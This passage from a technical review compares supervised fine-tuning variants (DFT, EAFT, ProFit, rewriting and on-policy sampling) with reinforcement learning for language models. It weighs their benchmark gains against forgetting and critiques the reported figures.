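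Three other groups ran DFT as a baseline for their own methods. Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 general instructions, and Gan and colleagues on 100,000 NuminaMath examples. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a much larger Qwen3 model. The table gives average scores for some of their models. The tests differ between training sets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

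| Training data | Model | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.9 | 41.4 | 50.3 |
| General instructions | Qwen3-14B-Base | 53.1 | 51.2 | 56.4 |
| General instructions | OLMo-2-7B | 23.1 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| General instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 26.7 | 22.4 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 46.8 | 49.7 |
| NuminaMath | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.0 | 34.4 | 32.4 |
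| Large model's solutions | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 |
| Large model's solutions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| Large model's solutions | GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 |

DFT keeps its lead on the Qwen base models, including in the tests by Liu and colleagues, who sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so temperature alone doesn't explain the lead. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, the lead is only about 3 points, compared with 13.6 in the original paper. Gan and colleagues trained on the same dataset, but the untrained model scored higher in their tests (30.16 against 19.38 on the AMC 2023 competition problems), so the evaluation conditions must have differed.

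On the other six models in the table, DFT does worse than SFT. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where training on the larger model's solutions raised the mathematics average by 22.7 points with SFT but only half as much with DFT. Presumably some of the tokens that DFT gave less weight were part of the new way of solving problems. Liu and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work with a compatible conclusion, that suppressing unlikely tokens helps in subjects where the model already has strong prior knowledge.

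*Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning* reports SFT and DFT scores identical to those of Wu and colleagues to the second decimal, so it isn't a further replication. Three of its five mathematics averages for its own method also don't match the scores beside them.

### Tokens that contradict a confident prediction

Probability alone can't distinguish two quite different situations. The model may give a token 5% because it has no idea what comes next, or because it is nearly certain of something else. Diao and colleagues separate the two with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability:

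$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

They call a token a "confident conflict" when both its probability and the entropy at its position are low. In their example, the model gives "ball" a high probability as the label for a picture, but the demonstration uses "truncated icosahedron". In real data these tokens were mostly names, rare technical terms and noise.

Such tokens were common in demonstrations and rare in the models' own responses. This is expected, because a model that gives "ball" a 95% probability will write something else only about once in 20 attempts. Tokens that contradict a confident model's prediction therefore come mainly from text it didn't write, which links them directly to off-policy data.

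In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues removed the loss on tokens that fell in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy. The tokens stayed in the text as context, but the model no longer learned to produce them. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their general benchmarks. They then replaced the mask with a gradual weight, which they call Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EAFT}} = -\sum_t \frac{H_t}{\log 20} \log p_t$$

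EAFT computes $H_t$ over only the 20 most likely tokens to save time. Dividing by $\log 20$, the highest entropy that 20 tokens can have, keeps the weight between zero and one. For example, if a demonstration token has probability 0.05 and one other token has the remaining 0.95, EAFT gives the demonstration token a weight of about 0.07. If 20 tokens have probability 0.05 each, its weight is 1. DFT would give it a weight of 0.05 in both cases.

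All the models were trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The general score is the average of the scores on MMLU, which tests broad knowledge; IFEval, which tests following instructions; and CLUEWSC, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to in Chinese.

| Model | Maths: before / SFT / EAFT | General: before / SFT / EAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 / 69.4 / 69.3 | 81.1 / 76.5 / 80.1 |
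| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 / 66.5 / 65.5 | 84.8 / 81.6 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 40.1 / 39.4 | 76.6 / 70.6 / 72.7 |

EAFT learned nearly as much mathematics as SFT and forgot less on all three models. The same held for medical questions, where SFT cut a Qwen3 reasoning model's general score from 86.1 to 81.3 and EAFT cut it to 84.5. The difference was smaller in training on the use of software tools, where the score fell by 6.3 points with SFT and 3.6 with EAFT. Most of the drop in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average came from one test, CLUEWSC, where its score fell by almost 11 points. The 32-billion-parameter model improved on that test after the same training.

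Diao and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than the result. They argue that a confident conflict produces a very large gradient, and that gradients are smaller where the model is uncertain. At the logits the difference is small. For the token with probability 0.05, the gradient vector has length 1.34 when one other token has all the remaining probability and 0.97 when 19 others share it equally. The ratio cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$ for a given target probability. If conflicts do special damage, it's more likely because they push hard against a single established prediction than because the gradient is unusually large.

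DFT's results make even that account doubtful. DFT gives very little weight to all unlikely tokens, including confident conflicts. In Diao and colleagues' tests, it lowered the general score by 3.0 points on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, less than the 4.6 points under SFT. But it lowered the score more than SFT did on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (4.1 points against 3.2) and GLM4-9B (8.4 against 6.0). Giving these tokens very little weight was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting.

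EAFT differs from DFT in two ways that could account for this. It keeps training on unlikely tokens where the model is unsure, and it gives less weight to the many tokens that the model already predicts confidently and correctly, which reduces training on most of the text. Masking an equally large random set of tokens would help to show how much this reduction contributes.

Diao and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the design. Correcting an outdated fact means training the model on a confident conflict, so EAFT will hinder the correction. It will also make it harder to correct any mistake the model makes with high confidence.

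### Cutting tokens off at a threshold

ProFit, a method from Liu and colleagues, drops the loss on tokens below a chosen probability and trains normally on the rest. The idea came from an analysis in which Gemini 3 Pro labelled tokens in reference answers as either essential to the reasoning or interchangeable wording. Most low-probability tokens were interchangeable, and Liu and colleagues argue that masking such tokens stops the model from memorising one writer's phrasing.

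ProFit's advantage over SFT depended heavily on the model family. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 41.4 over five tests after SFT and 52.3 after ProFit. SFT on just 2,000 instructions cut this model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.5 to 55.4. ProFit avoided this damage, which accounts for much of the gap. The differences were negligible for Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 26.7 after SFT and 27.0 after ProFit, and for OLMo-2-7B, which averaged 28.0 after SFT and 28.5 after ProFit.

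Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment and trained only on tokens with a probability below 0.1. Over five epochs, scores on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, peaked early and declined from the third epoch to the fifth. On IFEval the model stayed below 30%, while models trained on the more likely tokens settled around 50%. The average over all the tests stayed between 40% and 50%, compared with a peak of 54.9% for SFT on every token.

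They interpret the decline as overfitting to inessential wording, which fits because it is gradual rather than explosive. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary SFT than it seems, because a model that trains only on unlikely tokens also loses the steadying influence of all the others. Unlikely tokens could be harmful alone but harmless when the model trains on the rest too.

At positions where the model is uncertain, ProFit discards unlikely tokens as loose phrasing, while EAFT keeps them as the material worth learning. A baseline in the ProFit experiments that trained only on high-entropy tokens finished within two points of SFT on all five models, sometimes above and sometimes below. This suggests that most of what a model learns from SFT, both good and bad, comes from uncertain positions. In the EAFT paper, Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy,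 whatever their probability, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's mathematics average fell to 65.6, below its score before training.

GFT, the method of Gan and colleagues, applies the DFT weight to tokens whose probability is below a threshold and the full SFT loss to tokens above it. The best threshold was about 0.7. Most of GFT's improvement comes from another component, which compares groups of good and bad responses. Without that component, the threshold raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 31.25 to 35.78 on AMC 2023 and from 60.66 to 63.91 on the MATH benchmark. Plain DFT reached 36.40 and 64.35, so restoring the full loss on likely tokens brought no visible benefit.

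### Smaller steps

Giving some tokens less weight makes the gradient smaller, which can make the update step smaller. The reweighted loss may therefore work mainly as a lower learning rate, which would be an alternative explanation for all of these results. With plain gradient descent, reweighting and lowering the learning rate would have largely overlapping effects. AdamW's rescaling cancels most of any uniform shrinkage in the gradient, but the unlikely tokens still have less influence relative to the others, so the model moves less towards unfamiliar text.

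Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with both losses at four learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 2×10⁻⁴. Both losses did best at the two middle rates, but DFT scored higher than SFT in mathematics at all four, so on this model and dataset its advantage didn't depend on which of these rates was used. This comparison covers only mathematics scores, so it can't settle whether SFT at a lower learning rate would have forgotten less.

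*Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning* comes closest to measuring instability in the sense of erratic gradients. Its method keeps DFT's token weights and also weights whole examples, so that an example one standard deviation less likely than the batch average counts for 37% as much. The variance of the gradient's length was 4.85 under SFT, 2.61 under DFT and 1.72 under the new method. Smaller gradients alone could explain this drop, because variance grows with the square of scale. Multiplying every SFT gradient by 0.73 would also bring 4.85 down to 2.61, but the gradients would vary just as much relative to their average length. To show that training was steadier, the comparison would have to measure gradient lengths relative to their average under each method.

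Anchored Learning, from *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (May 2026), explicitly limits the size of the step. It sets a target halfway between the current predictions of the model in training and those of a frozen SFT model, and updates that target every five epochs, for five rounds. If the model in training initially gives a demonstration token a probability of 0.001 and the frozen model gives it 0.9, SFT would use a target of 1 from the first step, while averaging the two probabilities gives a first target of 0.45. The default method averages the logits instead, which would give a first target of about 0.09 if the vocabulary had only two tokens.

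A short proof limits how far each target $q$ can lie from the current model $p$. When the program averages probabilities with a share $\alpha$ for the frozen model,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \leq \alpha \, \text{KL}(p_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, p)$$

This limits how far the model moves in each round, but not in total. If the model in training matched every target exactly, its remaining distance from the frozen SFT model would halve each round. After five rounds, its predictions would be 97% those of the SFT model, so it would show nearly the same forgetting. Any abilities the method preserves must therefore be due to the path training takes or to the model matching the targets imperfectly.

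With the moving target, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 18.4% to 93.6% on iGSM, a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, while its average on general tests fell from 57.1% to 53.3%. The paper reports a degradation of more than 53% under standard SFT. But SFT at a tenth of the learning rate reached 93.0% on iGSM and 49.6% on the general tests, so lowering the learning rate alone prevented most of the loss. The moving target added 3.7 points on the general tests and required one and a half to two times the computation. At 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it added 2.1 and 2.4 points.

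### The same loss on the model's own answers

All of these experiments hold the demonstrations fixed, so any difference in outcome must come from the training method. They are therefore good evidence that some tokens do more harm than others, but they don't show whether the source of the text contributed to the harm. Testing that would require running the same comparison on text from another source.

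Wu and colleagues did so in a side experiment, though they present it as a test of DFT in an RL setting. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer 100,000 mathematics questions four times each, kept about 140,000 correct answers, and trained the original model on them with each loss.

| Training text | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath demonstrations | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| The model's own correct answers | 23.97 | 35.43 |

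DFT outscored SFT by 11.5 points when the model trained on its own answers and by 13.6 when it trained on the demonstrations. Switching from the demonstrations to the model's own answers made a smaller difference. It added 6.0 points under SFT and 3.9 under DFT, which includes the effect of keeping only correct answers to questions the model could already solve. The experiment used one small model, and its own answers became slightly off-policy once training began. Still, the similar gains on both kinds of text suggest sharpening, because if DFT mainly repaired a mismatch between the model and its data, it should have helped little on the model's own answers.

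## Experiments that replace demonstrations with the model's own wording

Training on the model's own version of a demonstration usually gives better results than training on the original, even with the same SFT loss. Since 2024, several groups have reported higher accuracy, less forgetting or both. The cause is hard to isolate because a rewritten solution differs from the original in length, content and format as well as in likelihood. The most tightly controlled comparison was between fresh samples from a model and slightly older samples from the same model, and training on the fresh samples gave much better results. However, some runs that used fresh samples still collapsed.

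### Rewriting with the answer in view

The idea of restating demonstrations in the model's own style goes back to Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They suspected that forgetting comes from the gap between the fine-tuning data and what the model would write itself. They give the model each instruction with its reference answer and ask it to respond in its own words. For mathematics problems, they keep the rewrite only if its final answer matches the reference, and otherwise use the original reference answer. They then run ordinary SFT on the resulting data.

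Most of their experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat and LoRA. The table shows what happened when they trained it to call software functions.

| Training text | Function calls | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| Original answers | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Rewritten answers | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |

Training on the rewritten answers taught the model the task at least as well as training on the originals, and it left the model's other abilities intact. Yang and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in the data. As the share rose, the model's parameters changed less and its scores improved.

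Rewriting did not always prevent forgetting. Training on a coding dataset lowered the function-calling score from 19.6 to 3.6 with the original answers and to 8.0 with the rewrites. The largest benefit was in general helpfulness, which GPT-4 judged by comparing the model's answers with those of an older model. Training on GSM8K's original solutions cut the win rate from 66% to 23%, while training on the rewrites left it at 67%. GSM8K's solutions are terse, so some of that drop may reflect curt answers rather than lost ability. Scores on general-knowledge tests barely changed with either kind of text.

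### Keeping correct solutions and re-solving the rest

In *Mind the Gap* (September 2025), Zhao and colleagues first sampled ten solutions to each problem from the model without showing it the reference solution, and kept one correct solution at random. If all ten failed, they showed the model the reference solution, asked it to solve the problem again "in your own way", and sampled ten more. They kept the reference text only if those ten also failed.

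They applied this to about 48,000 NuminaMath problems with two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the Qwen model, the average log-probabilities of the solutions were:

| Outcome | Problems | Reference solution | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved unaided | 28,752 | −184 | −83 |
| Solved with guidance | 11,620 | −281 | −259 |
| Never solved | 7,634 | −296 | none |

The model assigned guided solutions only slightly higher probability than the reference text. It could see the answer when it wrote them, so they contain steps it would rarely have taken alone. The original solutions were kept for the 16% of problems that the model never solved, and these were the least likely under the model. Rewriting therefore made the least difference to the text that should do the most harm if the off-policy explanation is correct.

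Zhao and colleagues tested the models on MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, averaging over 16 sampled answers per question. They trained with both the ordinary SFT loss and the DFT loss. Their full method uses the token weight from the DFT loss as its simplified importance weight.

| Model | Before | SFT | SFT, rewritten | DFT | DFT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
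| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.67 | 23.23 | 30.33 | 36.61 | 42.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.41 | 11.39 | 19.14 | 22.54 | 24.05 |

Comparing the two SFT columns best isolates the effect of rewriting, because both use the same problems and loss. Rewriting added 7.1 points for Qwen and 7.8 for Llama, enough that SFT raised Llama's score instead of lowering it. On AIME 2024, a hard competition test, SFT on the reference solutions cut Qwen's score from 7.50 to 2.06, while SFT on the rewritten data raised it to 8.54. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the instruction-tuned Llama model benefits less from rewriting, but this is true only with the DFT loss.

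An ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, tested the two kinds of replacement separately. With the DFT loss on Qwen, replacing demonstrations only for problems the model solved unaided raised the average score from 36.61 to 38.83, and replacing them only for problems it solved with guidance raised it to 38.36. The guided solutions helped almost as much, even though there were fewer than half as many of them and they were hardly more likely under the model than the original demonstrations. That is hard to explain by likelihood alone, although differences of half a point between training runs could easily be chance.

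The evidence for greater stability is weaker than the evidence for higher accuracy. Zhao and colleagues cite lower training loss and smoother convergence, but a model's loss on its own solutions is lower from the start. They also did not test for forgetting outside mathematics.

### A statistic for whether text fits the model

A token's log-probability may be low only because the model was unsure, the ambiguity that EAFT uses entropy to resolve. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, correct for this by adding the entropy $H$ of the model's prediction at that position:

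$$\varphi_t = \log p_t(y_t) + H_t$$

Because $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the model's own samples, $\varphi$ has an expected value of $-H + H = 0$ for a token the model wrote, however hard the token is to predict. A token with probability 0.05 scores about −2.8 if one other token has the remaining probability, and zero if it is one of 20 equally likely tokens. Summed over a response, the score fluctuates around zero for the model's own text and tends to fall for text from elsewhere.

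Zhang and colleagues prove that, among statistics that add some function of the model's prediction to the log-probability, this statistic best separates the two kinds of text under their signal-to-noise measure. In real datasets, most tokens in outside text looked normal, and a few extreme values, often at connecting words, produced most of the difference.

A score near zero does not prove that the model wrote the text. For tokens from a source $q$, the appendix gives the expected score as

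$$\mathbb{E}_q[\varphi] = -\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + H(p) - H(q)$$

while the main text leaves out the two entropy terms. These can matter. If the model is evenly split between "so" and "thus" and a writer always chooses "so", the KL divergence is 0.69 but $\varphi$ is exactly zero. Text that sticks to the model's favourite tokens can even score above zero. Samples from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 0.012 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.067 at 0.1. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean that text is closer to on-policy.

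#### Hinted decoding

Zhang and colleagues use the idea to generate correct solutions that still fit the model. Hinted decoding runs two copies of the same model side by side. One copy has seen the reference answer and the other has seen only the question. At each token, the program blends their predictions:

$$\log p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{informed}} + \lambda \log p_{\text{uninformed}} + \text{constant}$$

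The weight $\lambda$ rises with the informed copy's uncertainty, at a rate set by a parameter $\beta$. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and $\beta = 10$, $\lambda$ is about 0.05 when the informed copy gives one token a probability of 99%, and 0.58 when it splits the probability evenly between two tokens. The informed copy therefore determines the critical steps, while the uninformed copy has more influence on phrasing. The uninformed copy generates the final answer, so a mistake in the reasoning tends to produce a wrong answer, which a program can detect and discard.

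This can bring in new content, as in one problem about finding the sum of the squares of an equation's roots. The reference solution used a shortcut relating the roots to the equation's coefficients. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct calculated each root separately and made an error in the final addition. The hinted version began in Qwen's style but switched to the shortcut for the sum. Its average $\varphi$ was 0.03, compared with −0.25 for the reference and 0.04 for Qwen's wrong answer.

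On problems that the model cannot solve, there is a trade-off between the correctness of the training data and its fit with the model's own wording. Zhang and colleagues tested this on questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all eight attempts.

| Method | Correct | Average $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with the answer in view ($\beta = 0$) | 100% | −0.113 |
| Hinted decoding, $\beta = 3$ | 95.8% | −0.058 |
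| Hinted decoding, $\beta = 5$ | 70.8% | −0.016 |
| Hinted decoding, $\beta = 10$ | 54.2% | 0.048 |
| Model alone, temperature 0.3 | 0% | 0.052 |

At the setting where the text matched the model's ordinary output, almost half the solutions were wrong. The percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test may have had only 24 questions.

For training, they used DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They kept the model's own answer where its first attempt was correct and rewrote only the failures. They also searched for the best learning rate for each method, so an ill-chosen rate for ordinary SFT is a less likely explanation here than in most such comparisons. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the SFT loss:

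| Training text | Competition maths | Other maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.48 | 52.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 30.07 | 48.33 |
| Own correct answers only | 33.88 | 52.79 |
| Own answers plus ordinary rewrites | 35.09 | 52.39 |
| Own answers plus hinted decoding | 36.63 | 53.42 |

Training the model on its own correct answers avoided the damage but taught it very little. Both kinds of rewriting add problems that the model had failed, so comparing them better shows how much a closer fit to the model helps. The difference is 1.5 points on competition problems and 1.0 on the others.

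The appendix gives different figures for the same model. There, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scores 15.1 on competition problems, and hinted decoding scores 34.1, barely above the untrained model. The results for forgetting also differ. In the main table, general reasoning falls from 61.8 to 59.9 with DeepSeek-R1's solutions and to 60.3 with hinted decoding, a trivial difference between the methods. In the appendix, it falls to 56.9 and 61.2 respectively. The main table's general-reasoning scores for SFT, DFT and EAFT match the appendix's scores for another model, which suggests a copying error. Rewriting does better than the original solutions in both tables, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The March 2026 preprint describes the method as surpassing established offline RL algorithms, while the ICML abstract of *Towards On-Policy SFT* describes it as on par with them.

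### Correctness, length and content

Rewriting usually includes a check on the final answer, so it may help partly by removing bad solutions. To test this, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained small models on a stronger model's solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. These could work better than correct solutions written by people. On the MATH benchmark, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B both scored 23% after training on model-written solutions, compared with 17% and 19% after training on human-written ones. Filtering for correctness therefore can't fully explain why rewriting helps.

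Correctness still mattered on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

Training loss also started lower on the model-written solutions than on the human ones, which is consistent with their being closer to the models being trained. But a stronger model may also explain its steps more fully than a person. Chandra and colleagues partly controlled for this by having a language model paraphrase the human solutions, which also improved results. A paraphrase keeps more of the original reasoning than a new solution, although it can still add steps or change the length.

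Length and content can matter even when the same model wrote all the text. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two sets of 800 correct answers that the model had written, one set without help and the other with access to a full solution.

| Training text | Typical length | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
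|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Own answers, unaided | 12,000 tokens | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Own answers, solution in view | 2,000 tokens | 20.2 | 65.5 |

When the model could see the solution, it had no need to explore or check its work. In a related sample of 100 problems, words such as "wait" and "maybe" appeared about 9 times per answer when the solution was provided, compared with 183 times in unaided answers. Kim and colleagues argue that training on the confident answers suppressed the model's habit of expressing doubt, which helps it catch its mistakes.

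This experiment controls for correctness and the identity of the writer. It doesn't separate the effect of length from that of hesitation, and the guided answers were probably also less likely under the model once it could no longer see the solution. Still, it shows that training a model on its own restatements of solutions can severely damage it. The risk may be smaller for models that don't rely on long reasoning, which would fit the good results in *Mind the Gap*.

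Two later methods try to control the quality of the rewrites, but they do not equalise length. *RAFT* (2026) uses several models to score the rewrites because rewriting can change the original meaning. Wang and colleagues use RL to train a separate rewriting model, partly because fixed prompts can produce too little variety.

### Fresh and stale samples from the same model

A better test of whether data must be on-policy changes only the age of the samples and keeps the model that generates them, the filter and the loss the same. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, while trying to shorten the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

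Their main method samples several answers per question from the current model, keeps those that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and applies the SFT loss to them. It then samples again from the updated model. The procedure is equivalent to RL with a reward of one for a correct, short answer and zero for anything else, without the usual subtraction of the group's average reward. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it cut the average answer length from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, while accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%.

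Both versions sampled eight answers per question and applied the same filter. The fresh version sampled continually during training. The stale version generated answers to 50 steps' worth of questions at once, trained on that fixed set for one epoch, and then generated another set. It did this seven times, matching 350 steps of fresh training. On MATH-500, the fresh version quickly shortened its answers and kept its accuracy, while the stale version shortened them only modestly and lost a substantial amount of accuracy.

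Style, correctness and a stronger teacher cannot explain this result. Low likelihood is also a doubtful explanation, because the stale answers came from the same model shortly before. A general property of likelihood gradients offers a partial explanation:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

On average, then, training on a model's fresh, unfiltered samples does not change the model. Any consistent change comes from the filter and stops once every answer passes. With stale samples, the average gradient also pulls the model towards the older version that generated them. This could explain why the model's answers shortened more slowly, but it does not so easily explain why accuracy fell.

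The comparison covers only one model and one benchmark, and stale samples were not always harmful in other experiments. Kim and colleagues sampled the model's unaided answers once, and training on them changed the model little. Wu and colleagues also sampled once before training, and SFT on those answers beat SFT on the original demonstrations. Neither group repeatedly selected for short answers, and such selection may be what makes stale samples harmful.

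Zhao, Chen and colleagues also found that training the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model on fresh samples failed at some sampling temperatures. At 0.3 and 0.6, answers became too short and accuracy declined or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss kept rising. They attribute both failures to sampling off-policy, since only a temperature of 1.0 draws from the model's actual probabilities. If so, the low-temperature failures count against the likelihood explanation, because the model assigns higher probability to low-temperature samples than to its ordinary samples. The successful runs were not perfectly on-policy either, because they excluded the least likely tokens, which made up about 5% of the probability at each step.

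The choice of loss could also cause a collapse, even with on-policy data. At a temperature of 1.0, dividing each answer's loss by its own length reduced both answer length and accuracy to nearly zero after about 250 steps. Dividing by the length of the longest answer in the batch kept training stable. With the first formula, each token in a 350-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 3,500-token answer, so short answers push the model toward even shorter ones.

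Mixing fresh samples with expert text brings smaller gains. *RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the model's own correct answers to the expert solution for each problem, and gives the expert solution more weight when the model often fails. With the ordinary SFT loss, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's mathematics average from 13.48 to 14.38. With DFT's token weights, the full method reached 27.72, compared with 25.05 without the model's own answers. Most of that gain depended on the weighting, because a version that included those answers but weighted every solution equally reached 25.53. Using more samples did not reliably help. The score peaked at 29.33 with five attempts per problem and fell to 26.37 with nine.

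Miao and colleagues also measured the share of parameters that changed by more than 0.00001 in a training step. At the end of training, the share was 25.5% for SFT on expert solutions alone and 24.8% for their method, so SFT on expert text did not change noticeably more parameters.

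## Comparisons of whole methods: SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation on the model's own outputs

Models trained with RL usually keep more of their older abilities than models trained with SFT, even when both reach the same score on the new task. Two groups reported this in autumn 2025, and both attributed it to RL's use of the model's own text. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), credits such findings with inspiring many on-policy methods. The difference in forgetting is large and appears in several model families, but it is less clear which feature of RL causes it.

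### Forgetting under SFT and RL

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and requests that call for a software tool. SFT and RL used the same prompts. The RL runs used GRPO, with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The SFT runs used worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested each model on six general benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

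The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings, because a single pair of runs could mislead when a more aggressive run tends to both learn more and forget more. They then compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. RL improved the new task while scores on the old ones barely changed, whereas SFT matched RL's new-task scores only by losing older abilities. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses on old tasks. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers. SFT had much the same trade-off on 7- and 14-billion-parameter models as on the 3-billion-parameter one.

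The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

This quantity is large when the fine-tuned model gives low probability to responses that the starting model would have written. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks. Among the language models, a quadratic function of this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

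### A toy problem with many correct answers

Language models are too expensive to train to completion hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

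They compared RL with SFT on three sets of labels. One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose at random between 0 and 4, or between 1 and 5. An "oracle" set followed the starting network's own probabilities for the correct answers. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the network gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. The three sets are all perfectly correct, but they lie at different distances from the network:

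| Labels for a picture of a 4 | KL from labels to starting network |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.83 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 1.14 |
| Any even digit, equally often (oracle) | 0.22 |

Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL shift, whichever method or labels produced the shift, and a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the network's weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure used. SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL did.

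This last result matters most for the off-policy explanation, because the ordinary SFT loss on fixed labels gave the best trade-off. Shenfeld and colleagues also ran SFT on answers from an RL-trained model. Those answers were off-policy for the model learning from them, yet it forgot no more than it did under RL. In these experiments, the forgetting came from how far the training target was from the model, and off-policy data did no harm when the target was close.

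When the training target is a single fixed demonstration, its KL divergence from the starting model equals the SFT loss before training, which is the demonstration's negative log-likelihood. This was 7.93 for the human solution to the percentage problem and 0.77 for the model's own. When the target is the model's own responses with the wrong ones removed, the divergence is $-\log$ of the model's probability of being right, or 0.22 for a model that is right 80% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution that is always correct has a smaller KL divergence from the model. If the reward is one for a correct response and zero for a wrong one, each RL update moves the model towards this filtered distribution, which is recomputed from the current model at every step.

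This is a better argument against unlikely demonstrations than the one from inverse probabilities, because it concerns the solution training reaches and does not depend on oversized gradients. But the proof that RL ends at the closest solution assumes a mathematically simple family of policies, which neural networks generally don't form. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a shift on the new task should harm performance on the old ones.

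### Which part of RL prevents forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues found on the chemistry task that negative examples don't explain the difference between RL and SFT, even though RL makes wrong answers less likely and SFT never does. They tested two further methods. One trained only on correct answers sampled from the current model, which amounts to SFT on fresh samples, and it behaved like GRPO. The other, SimPO, used fixed text from other models and made the wrong answers less likely, and it behaved like SFT.

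In *Retaining by Doing* (2025, later published at ICML 2026), Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion with more models. They trained Llama and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer MMLU questions or solve Countdown puzzles. The SFT demonstrations were correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They measured forgetting on the tasks a model had not trained on, along with competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

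| Model and training task | SFT: gain / loss | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
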